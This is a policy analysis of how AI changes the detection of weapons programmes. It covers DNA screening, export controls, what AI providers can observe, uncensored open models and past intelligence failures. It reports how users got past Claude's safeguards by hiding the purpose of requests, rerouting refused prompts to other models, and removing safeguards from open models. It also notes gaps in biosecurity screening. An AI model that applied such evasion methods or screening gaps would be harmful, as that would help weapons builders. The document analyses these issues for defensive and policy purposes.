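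On this evidence, an open model in September 2026 could help with the simplest attack software, such as code for dropping something on a stationary target, but was far behind on hitting a moving one. Moonshot AI has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic regards the scores as a floor because the models had no internet access and no human partner to correct their mistakes. The simulation was simpler than real flight, and no one flew the code on hardware. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells closed models that compete with Kimi, although its own Sonnet 5 did not do well in the table.

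The tests did not measure uplift, since no comparison group attempted the same tasks without AI. But they suggest which traces would disappear. A group that once had to find a guidance engineer, who might go to the police, could use a downloaded model to do some of the engineer's work. The group would still need airframes, motors, explosives and somewhere to fly. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

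### The traces each weapon leaves

AI lowers the barrier more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because the main barrier is knowledge for the former and material for the latter, according to George Mason University's (2024) account of Ouagrham-Gormley's research. Biological programmes also left only small material traces even before AI.

| Weapon | Work that AI shortens | Traces that remain | Size of the traces | Who holds the records |
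|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Calculations, engineering software, reading the literature | Uranium, specialised equipment, large plants, a skilled workforce | Large, over years | Exporters, customs, international inspectors, satellite operators |
| Radiological | Little, since the material already exists | A missing or stolen source, radiation | Small, but distinctive | Licensing bodies, hospitals, industrial users, border detectors |
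| Chemical | Planning and troubleshooting production | Precursor purchases, protective and processing equipment, fumes, waste, accidents | Large for a military stockpile, small for one attack | Chemical sellers, customs, treaty inspectors, waste firms |
| Biological | Digital design, laboratory plans, troubleshooting | DNA or pathogen orders, laboratory supplies, accidental infections | Small and mostly dual-use | DNA suppliers, culture collections, equipment sellers, hospitals |
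| Drones and rockets | Guidance and control software, design | Parts, explosives or their ingredients, test flights and launches | Small for drones, larger for big rockets | Online shops, chemical sellers, customs, witnesses |

The size of the traces depends on who is building the weapon as well as on its type. A state that wants a chemical arsenal needs tonnes of precursors, while someone planning a single attack needs far less, and their order looks much like any other customer's. A state may also own the factories and keep the records itself, so no outside supplier learns of the purchase.

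AI may reduce some of the remaining traces without removing them. Good advice would mean fewer failed experiments, and therefore fewer repeat purchases and accidents. This weakens CSIS's argument that extensive experiments give agencies more chances to notice a group. But AI could also persuade more people that a weapon is within their reach. More of them would then try, and most beginners would make mistakes that somebody notices.

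AI changes little for nuclear weapons, because a state able to build an enrichment plant has its own physicists. An agency can learn almost nothing about a drone programme from purchases of parts alone, so it has to rely on evidence about the explosives or the people involved.

### Checking DNA orders

Biology has one fairly narrow chokepoint, the companies that make DNA to order. Many laboratories buy DNA from them instead of making it, and a company can check each order before shipping. Software compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check whether the customer is a real institution with a plausible reason for the order, then fill, refuse or report it. Checking customers matters as much as checking sequences, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons builder might order the same sequence.

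The check leaves a record with a private company, and an intelligence agency normally learns of an order only if the company reports it or the agency already has a reason to ask.

Many suppliers screen voluntarily, but not all do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group that wants mandatory screening, cites recent tests in which several US companies were willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. A buyer needs to find only one careless supplier to get around the screening that others do.

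Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, create another gap. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects them to become more capable and easier to obtain. It argues that cryptographic methods could enforce central screening even on machines with no internet connection. Screening software can also fail to recognise a dangerous sequence, and *ABC-Bench* suggests that AI agents are already good at finding such failures. Suppliers can respond by improving the software and checking customers more carefully.

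### Who has to screen in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises it. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, using software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check who their customers are, tell the authorities about orders that raise an alarm, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

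The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and replaces a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The most useful change for agencies may be that verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which gives investigators a lead without any search of the public's data.

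The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind private buyers. A company, hobbyist or cult that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also points out that a later administration could revise the policy.

王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on new US rules for synthetic DNA, gives the views of several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will make misuse harder, but he finds some of their key wording vague and worries about buyers who split their purchases across suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules leave out benchtop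 DNA synthesisers already in use, and that people can obtain dangerous pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Congress could extend screening to every supplier. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Neither bill has become law, and if neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI is aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

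Britain's government published screening guidance in October 2024. It asks suppliers to check both orders and customers but is not legally binding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That incentive would not apply to suppliers who sell only in their own countries.

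### Chemicals, exports and payments

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declare plants that handle the most sensitive substances in significant quantities, and inspectors visit them. This system can reveal diversion from a factory, but it was not designed to find a small hidden workshop.

Governments rely on shopkeepers to help detect the smallest weapons projects. Since February 2021 EU law has barred members of the public from buying the riskier ingredients for homemade explosives without a licence. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours, including purchases of some less tightly controlled chemicals. Britain has a similar system. In the United States much of this reporting is voluntary. Congress also let a separate programme lapse in July 2023, which had required high-risk chemical sites to protect their stocks.

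A shop assistant can notice and report a customer who buys an unusual quantity with cash and can't explain why. Such reporting is much weaker against someone with a good cover story, and a report helps only if somebody follows it up. In Brent and McKelvey's case, the bomber made a small chemical purchase abroad, and Norwegian customs passed on his name months before his attack in 2011.

Export controls apply the same principle to trade between countries. Groups of supplier states agree lists of sensitive goods, and an exporter needs a licence to sell them abroad. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear equipment, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and larger drones. Many countries also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer wants them for a weapon. The government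 learns from a licence application who the buyer is, what they are buying and what they say it is for.

These controls can slow a programme down even when they do not reveal it. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a secret biological programme that has to collect equipment from many sources ends up with parts that do not fit together and must do more research to make them work. An AI adviser might help with that research, but it could not supply a missing part. Export controls apply at borders, so they do not cover domestic purchases, and a front company or a middleman in a third country can disguise the real buyer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA screening and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but finds that the authorities lack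 the enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

Banks see the payments for a weapons programme's supplies, check customers against sanctions lists and report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. A payment of a few thousand pounds to a laboratory supplier looks like thousands of others, so financial records are better for exposing a state's network of front companies than the purchases of someone building a weapon alone. The records become much more useful once an agency has a name to search for.

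### Remote laboratories

Some companies use robots or technicians to carry out experiments for customers, who send instructions over the internet. This could suit a weapons builder who has good AI advice but no practical skill, since the company does the laboratory work that the novices in the 2025 trial struggled with. It also leaves the company with a detailed record of what the customer wanted done.

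A remote laboratory can verify who its customers are, ask about the purpose of the work and refuse experiments with dangerous agents. It can spot trouble more easily than a DNA supplier, because it sees the whole experiment and not just one ingredient. But a customer may split a project among several companies, so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. The new American policy governs purchases of DNA and synthesisers but sets no general duty for companies that sell laboratory time. As these services grow, their customer checks will matter about as much as those of DNA suppliers.

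### Sampling air and sewage

Public health agencies also look for pathogens in the environment. People with many types of infection shed the pathogen into sewage, so wastewater tests can sometimes reveal an outbreak before hospitals do. Routine tests look for particular known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can also detect unfamiliar ones, but this costs more and usually works only after a fair number of people have been infected.

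Air sampling is meant to detect an attack sooner. The US Department of Homeland Security's BioWatch programme, which began in 2003, put air filters in more than 30 cities. Staff collected the filters by hand and took them to a laboratory, so a result could take a day and a half. Between 2003 and 2014 the system produced 149 positive results, none from an attack. Harmless natural relatives of the target organisms may explain many of them.

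Sewage testing and city filters detect a pathogen only after its release, when the weapon has already worked at least in part. The warning can still save many lives by speeding up treatment and quarantine, and genetic clues may help investigators work out where the pathogen came from. But neither method will find a sealed laboratory where nothing has leaked.

Nuclear work is different because production can contaminate the surroundings. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces with cloths and can tell from the microscopic particles they collect whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond what its owner declared. They must first get into or near the building, so an agency generally needs other evidence to know where to send them.

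### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing evidence would come from a laboratory trial with current models. Hong and colleagues tested systems that are now more than a year old, and supplied the laboratory and materials. A new trial could include open models with their safeguards removed, and people with laboratory experience as well as novices. It would have to be larger or use easier tasks. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The new trial should also ask participants to plan the purchase of harmless supplies, because purchasing is the stage an agency is most likely to see.

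A large effect of AI on novices' success in the lab would be alarming, but the risk of attacks wouldn't rise in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful. They thought a human-caused outbreak would then be twice as likely. This is only a judgement, and the forecasters had overestimated how many people would finish the first trial, but it fits with the fact that few people want to cause an outbreak.

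In a comparable trial for drones, teams with access to an open model and teams without it would build and fly unarmed aircraft in a closed area. The trial would show whether code that works in a simulator still works in wind, with cheap motors and a shaky camera, and how many test flights a team still needs.

Chokepoints are easier to test than people because authorised testers can place orders that ought to raise an alarm and count how many suppliers notice. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. By then, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through, so the public may learn the overall pass rate but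 not which suppliers failed.

Even with a 90% pass rate, one supplier in ten would still fail, and a buyer refused by one company can try another. The follow-up to a refusal therefore matters as much as the refusal. A test could follow each suspicious order from the supplier to the authorities and record whether they connected it with the buyer's other purchases, and how many days that took.

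## What AI companies can see and what is lost when a model runs offline

The company behind a closed model may see a project's aims, designs and failures because its users type them in, whereas a DNA or chemical supplier sees one purchase. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence so far of what such a company can learn about weapons work. It covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases of conventional weapons work and five of worrying biological research.

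### A guided-rocket project in Yemen

Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen working on three weapons at once: a rocket guided by a cheap flight computer about as powerful as a phone, a ballistic missile meant to travel more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic did not name the group, but Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) places it in territory held by the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran. The New York Times reporter Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis themselves.

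The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The software was meant to keep a rocket stable, work out its position and steer it, and Claude also helped to simulate a flight. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid what the software was for.

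The group then fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the builders returned to Claude for help working out why. A satellite or radar might have picked up the launch, but only someone who could read those conversations would have known what the builders thought had gone wrong.

Anthropic discovered the project through its own investigations, banned the accounts and passed information to partners in government and industry. It has no evidence that the group had a working weapon in service. However, the group had already built offline simulation tools that needed neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. The ban took away a capable assistant and left Anthropic unable to see the project, but the group kept its simulator, its hardware and whatever its members had learned.

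Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered this kind of work from recovered hardware and public sources. They often recover hardware only after somebody has fired or shipped the weapon. Anthropic's evidence came earlier, during design and testing, although the group had fired at least one rocket before it lost its accounts.

It is harder to say how much Claude helped, because the builders already had hardware and knew how to use it, and Anthropic saw only part of the programme. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security expert Schneier (2026) expects more such cases because AI makes expertise available to more people.

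### Russian drones and a Moscow purchasing office

A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. An onboard AI model would choose targets, which could include people, and order the detonation without asking a human. The team began in mid-May 2026 and got as far as loading code onto real circuit boards. It trained its target-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. The team said it had money from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

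In the other Russian case, someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft orders. The buyer looked for goods including German-made magnetic sensors and several thousand space-grade solar-cell wafers through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Each request looked like routine office work, but the buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could read those briefings, while a customs officer would have seen only a shipment with a civilian explanation.

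Three more cases involved Chinese military research. Much of this work broke Anthropic's rules without amounting to an illicit weapons programme, but the cases show the kind of evidence a provider collects.

### Biological research with an unclear purpose

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's automatic filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. They planned to look for mutations that made the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and to put those mutations into live virus. This work is dual-use because it can also help vaccine developers. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

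Anthropic investigated and found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts and notified other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days. Later material on the platform showed that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The other biological cases also gave Anthropic details that an outsider would struggle to get. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the labels on the data suggested that the laboratory had the virus in its freezers. Another user redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports, so a foreign agency that obtained those reports would have learned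 less than Anthropic did.

None of this established what the research was for. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, which is partly why it withheld their names, institutions and countries. But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the findings before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published evidence does not support that description, although Weber may have drawn on other knowledge of the countries involved.

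More complete records might not have settled the question. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If such a scientist used Claude today, an honest description of their work would not reveal the weapon. Anthropic also points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be less sophisticated, so a provider is best at recognising the intentions of careless amateurs.

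Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and probably harmless, even though the users were chosen because of who they worked for. Somebody with scientific training had to judge the rest. Whether a government may act on such ambiguous research depends on the law as well as the science.

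### From the company to the government

Anthropic shares what it finds with authorities "where appropriate", so the company decides what to tell governments and when. It may also ban a user before an agency has had time to watch the project and identify the other people in it. Anthropic's account of each case ends with the bans and referrals, so readers cannot tell whether any government already knew about the work, or whether the information led to an arrest, a seizure or a diplomatic protest. The cases are good evidence that a provider can notice weapons work, but they do little to show that its warnings help to stop it.

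AI companies cannot see everything done with their closed models either, because some business customers are promised that their questions and the answers will not be kept. The platform behind the chikungunya request had such an arrangement, so Anthropic has no record of much of what the platform's scientists asked. Anthropic now argues that companies offering advanced biological help must keep at least basic records and verify their users' identities.

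### What disappears offline

All these warnings depended on somebody using Claude. In one of the Chinese cases, a researcher built software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences, and changed its default scenario to targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran a separate AI model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic learned of that model only because the researcher also used Claude, and would not have known about any of the work if the researcher had done it all on the internal network.

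The platform in the chikungunya case automatically sent requests to more permissive models when Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic does not say whether any of those models were open, but either way it saw the harmless parts of a project and missed the parts that would have worried it most. Stricter refusals could make this problem worse by pushing the most suspicious requests to models that nobody monitors.

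Someone who uses an open model through a hosting service or the developer's own website still leaves records, sometimes with more companies than they realise. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi customers to Claude over one ten-day period. Those customers thought they were using Kimi, but both companies could read what they wrote. An agency loses these records completely only when the person building a weapon runs a private copy of the model.

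Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models matters here too, but its account includes failures that a purely promotional document would have left out, such as the platform operator's quick return. Sampling is a larger problem. Anthropic can count only the Claude users it noticed, so its cases cannot show whether hundreds of others work offline or almost none.

The Russian drone team and the virologists went to some trouble to reach Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, although they could have downloaded capable open models for free. Presumably they thought Claude was better and worth the risk of being seen, or they did not expect anyone to read their work. If they chose Claude for its quality, providers will keep receiving this kind of warning only while closed models remain clearly more useful for weapons work. A builder who needs only a certain level of help will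 stop needing Claude once an open model reaches that level.

Open models also acquire some of the abilities of closed ones. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using such material to train its Qwen models, many of which anyone can download. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the answers were about those subjects, but it did not acquire the stronger model's safeguards.

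### Modified models and download records

An agency that cannot read a builder's questions might try to find out who has the model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, records requests for the files, and an agency could look for people who downloaded versions with the safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models of this kind published there between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, often in a compressed form that is easier to run, so taking down one copy does not remove the model. About 41% of all the versions were small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

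The supply is also growing faster. People published about 89 new originals a month until a simpler tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier found 11,598 uncensored models on the same site. 10a Labs reached a similar total of 12,360, but its count included copies, merged models and harmful datasets.

Most people who want an uncensored model are not building weapons. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that used uncensored models. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and others offered erotic role play or processed documents. A quarter were openly meant for malicious purposes such as hacking and fraud. The models in the 2025 count averaged more than 15,000 downloads each, or roughly 180 million in total, so a list of everyone who had downloaded one would do little to help find a weapons builder.

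Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including repeated requests by automated software, so its figures do not show how many people downloaded a model. A laboratory can also download a model once and then serve hundreds of staff from its own machines. Other sites distribute the same models, and a Western agency would find it hard to obtain the records of a Chinese site. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which are the models people can most easily run at home.

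Download records are more useful once an agency has a suspect. They might show that a person under investigation for buying explosives ingredients had also obtained an uncensored model, and when, but they would not show what that person asked it.

### Checks on cloud customers

An agency could also look for the server-class machines that the largest open models need. One of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has weights of about 1.4 terabytes and can run on a server with eight of Nvidia's high-end B300 chips, according to Vast.ai's page *Kimi K3*. Vast.ai rents out such servers on demand. Another cloud company, Northflank, says Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for full commercial service. A single user could manage with far fewer chips, but would probably still have to rent them.

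Rental companies could verify their customers' identities, ask what large jobs are for and check names against sanctions lists. Their records would show who paid, which machines they used and for how long. The Russian drone team rented a machine to train its software, so the rental company may well have held a record of the project that Anthropic could not see. Investigators could use such a record to connect a false company name to a real bank account.

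A server rental company does not normally monitor what customers do on its machines, and it could not do so routinely without exposing its other customers' private work. It would know that someone had rented a powerful server for a week, as thousands of software firms and university departments do. Its records would not include a state using its own data centre or an amateur running a smaller model at home.

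Customer checks would therefore work best against small groups that want the newest open models but lack the hardware to run them. Even against these groups, the checks may not work for long. If small models continue to match the best AI of a year earlier, a user will be able to do at home next year what requires a rented server today.

### Testing a model to learn what to look for

Open release gives investigators one advantage, which is that they can download the same model as a weapons builder, remove its safeguards and see what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of worst-case test, in which testers retrain a model for harmful purposes. The results remain valid for a downloaded copy because the developer cannot change that copy.

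A good test would show which stages of a programme the model shortens and which still require a specialist, a supplier or a long series of experiments. Anthropic's drone tests are an early example. An agency could use such results to decide which suppliers to visit and what kind of failed experiment to look for, but it could not learn from them whether anyone is using the model or who they are.

The results also depend on what kind of attacker the testers imagine. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start. A model that barely helps a beginner over a weekend might help a trained biologist with a year and a laboratory. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release, the model scored only 1.2 percentage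 points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical biological work. OpenAI released the model even though it had concluded that doing so could add new biological risk.

Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who warns that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The testers may not have asked the right questions, and users may later find better ways to get information from the model. An agency that relied on a reassuring test result could watch for the wrong traces.

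According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the US government's voluntary framework for testing new AI models covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The framework, created by an executive order in June 2026, lets companies give officials access to new models for up to 30 days before other outside partners receive them. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that officials were considering adding open models. Even if they were added, the Chinese companies that make the strongest ones would have little reason to take part. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

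Officials can still test those models after release without anyone's cooperation. Besides its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI has published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3. But much of the government's attention is on hacking, which is also the subject of the classified tests that the June order requires. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Secrecy might keep useful details from weapons builders, but DNA suppliers and foreign police forces need to know which traces to look for.

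### The NSA's wish for access to every model

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main agency for intercepting communications, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that this could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one to test the security of classified systems. None of these would let the agency read what other customers type. To do that, it would need the company's records, which raise separate legal questions.

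With access to closed models, the NSA could find out what the best AI can do some months before open models catch up, and could use that AI to analyse its own data. It needs no special arrangement for models that are already open, which it can download like anyone else. Neither kind of access would reveal who is running a private copy.

The agency can also lose access to the best models. An export-control dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration temporarily cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The administration has since lifted the restrictions. Agencies that rely on better AI to make up for the evidence they lose when models run offline would also depend on good relations with the few companies that build it.

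### Evidence that would settle the question

Seized computers could provide the most direct evidence of whether weapons builders are moving offline. When police break up a plot, they can record whether the plotters used a closed model, a hosted open model or a private copy, and what each model contributed. A single case would prove little, but a register shared by several countries could show such a shift, although it would omit undetected plots.

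AI companies could publish how many suspected weapons cases they refer to governments each year, and governments could say how many of those they had not known about. The timing of these reports matters as much as their number. Losing them would be serious if they typically arrive months before any other sign of a project, but much less so if agencies usually know already from purchases or informants.

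An exercise could measure the loss more directly. One set of teams would plan a harmless but difficult engineering project with a closed model, and another would do the same with an open model on private machines. Analysts would receive purchase records for both sets but the AI company's alerts only for the first, and would try to pick out the teams from many ordinary customers. The organisers could then compare how many teams the analysts found in each set and how many days that took, and check whether download or cloud records made up any of the difference.

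## Which past programmes intelligence agencies found and which they missed

Official inquiries, courts and historians have reconstructed several secret weapons programmes in enough detail to compare them with what intelligence agencies believed at the time. Most of these programmes predate modern AI, but they show where detection tends to fail.

An agency may never obtain the information it needs, which is a failure of collection. It may have the information but misread it or not connect it with other evidence, which is a failure of analysis. Or officials may conclude that a programme probably exists but not stop it in time, which is a failure of action. AI should help most with analysis, because software can compare far more records than people can. It helps less when the evidence is out of an agency's reach, and hardly at all when officials already have the evidence and hesitate. How much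 it would have changed any past case is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Main traces | Who held them | When agencies understood them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | An anthrax outbreak, thousands of staff | The Soviet state | From 1989, through defectors | Diplomatic pressure, then a Russian admission in 1992 |
| Anthrax letters, United States | Laboratory records, bacterial DNA | A US Army laboratory | Years after the attack | The FBI named a suspect, who had died before trial |
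| Iraq | Metal tubes, satellite images, a defector's story | US and allied agencies | They misread them in 2002 | Invasion in March 2003 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Chemical purchases, fumes, sarin residue | Sellers, neighbours, local police | November 1994 | A raid two days after the Tokyo attack |
| Khan network and Libya | Orders and shipments of centrifuge parts | Suppliers, shippers, members of the network | By 2000 | A seized cargo, then disarmament |
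| Cologne ricin plot | Online purchases, messages, attempted travel | An online marketplace, police, members of the public | Within weeks, in 2018 | Arrest before an attack |

### Missing information: Biopreparat and al-Qaeda

Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, soon after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. It passed as a civilian organisation, while a small directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military side of the work. The clearest early sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Western specialists argued for more than a decade about whether to believe them.

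According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, the first two major defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme were Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main institutes and left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who left in the autumn of 1992. The programme had been running for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. American and British leaders then pressed Moscow in private, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

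Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, writing for Centrum Balticum, suggests using AI to search scientific papers, patents, purchase records and satellite images for signs of biological weapons work. Such a search might have revealed the Soviet programme sooner by picking out microbiologists who had stopped publishing, or factories with more fermentation equipment than their products required. Analysts would then probably have trusted the story about infected meat less. But the Soviet state owned the factories and censored the papers, so it controlled most of the data. Vogel also thinks AI has only a limited ability to infer intent, whereas Pasechnik could explain what the work was for.

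Al-Qaeda's biological programme in Afghanistan was much smaller, and US agencies underestimated it too. The evidence comes from a weapons commission that President George W. Bush appointed after the intelligence failure over Iraq. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) compares what agencies believed about several programmes with what investigators later found on the ground.

Before the invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001, analysts rightly judged that al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons. They thought it had probably obtained a small quantity of one dangerous biological agent, which the public version of the commission's report does not name. Documents US forces later found described an extensive, well-organised programme that had operated for two years before the September 11 attacks. It used several sites, two of which had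 commercial equipment and specially trained staff. The commission still doubted some of the reporting on how far the work had got.

Better analysis would have changed little in this case, because much of the evidence was in scientific articles and handwritten notes at a training camp. An agency could not search those notes from a distance, just as it could not read what someone types into an open model on a private laptop.

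### The anthrax letters

In the same autumn, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", but the FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. The FBI had first spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later compensated. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a US National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

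If the FBI was right about Ivins, he did not have to buy a pathogen, recruit anyone or ask for advice, so he left few of the traces that agencies usually look for. His employer held the most useful evidence, including records of the hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night. Software that monitored access to dangerous agents might have flagged those hours before he posted the letters. However, many scientists work late, and the pattern looked suspicious mainly because investigators already knew about the attack.

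### Wrong conclusions: Iraq

US agencies reported weapons in Iraq that did not exist. The legal news service JURIST's *WMD intelligence report* (2005) reproduces a 2005 commission's list of the government's pre-war claims that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. The commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. They had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and not made clear how much they were assuming.

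In one error, CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted a set of aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, partly because the specifications seemed too exacting for rockets. But Iraq had copied an Italian rocket, and the analysts made little effort to find out what specifications that rocket required. They also thought it suspicious that Iraq had bought the tubes through other countries, although it would have done the same for conventional weapons. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably not part of a nuclear programme.

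Satellite images misled analysts in a different way. In March 2002 the agency responsible for them began photographing Iraqi ammunition depots that it had not covered regularly before. Analysts had no record of normal activity there, so they could not tell whether the Iraqis had become busier or the satellites were just taking more pictures.

Human sources made the errors about Iraq worse. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball described mobile biological laboratories. When American forces found suspicious trailers in Iraq in 2003, CIA officers suggested testing him by showing him photographs of the trailers mixed with pictures of unrelated equipment. Other officials thought this unnecessary, and apparently nobody did it. CIA officers also assumed that sources who denied Iraq had such weapons were repeating the Iraqi government's line, and did not circulate their denials.

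An AI system that searched the resulting files would have found a one-sided collection of reports, and might have reached the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. Vogel says that AI assessments in general are only as good as the data that goes into them. CSIS adds that officials may defer to software even when the evidence is weak. But a well-designed system could have counted how often satellites photographed each depot, and warned analysts that the apparent increase in activity might not be real. It could also have shown how many separate reports depended on the same source.

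Saddam's behaviour would have been harder for any system to interpret. He had no stockpiles but acted as though he had something to hide, and one senior Iraqi official told investigators that even he had not been certain whether Iraq had any. Before the 2003 war, some US officials considered whether Saddam was bluffing out of pride or to deter his enemies, but they rejected the idea. Agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, so they had reason to fear doing so again.

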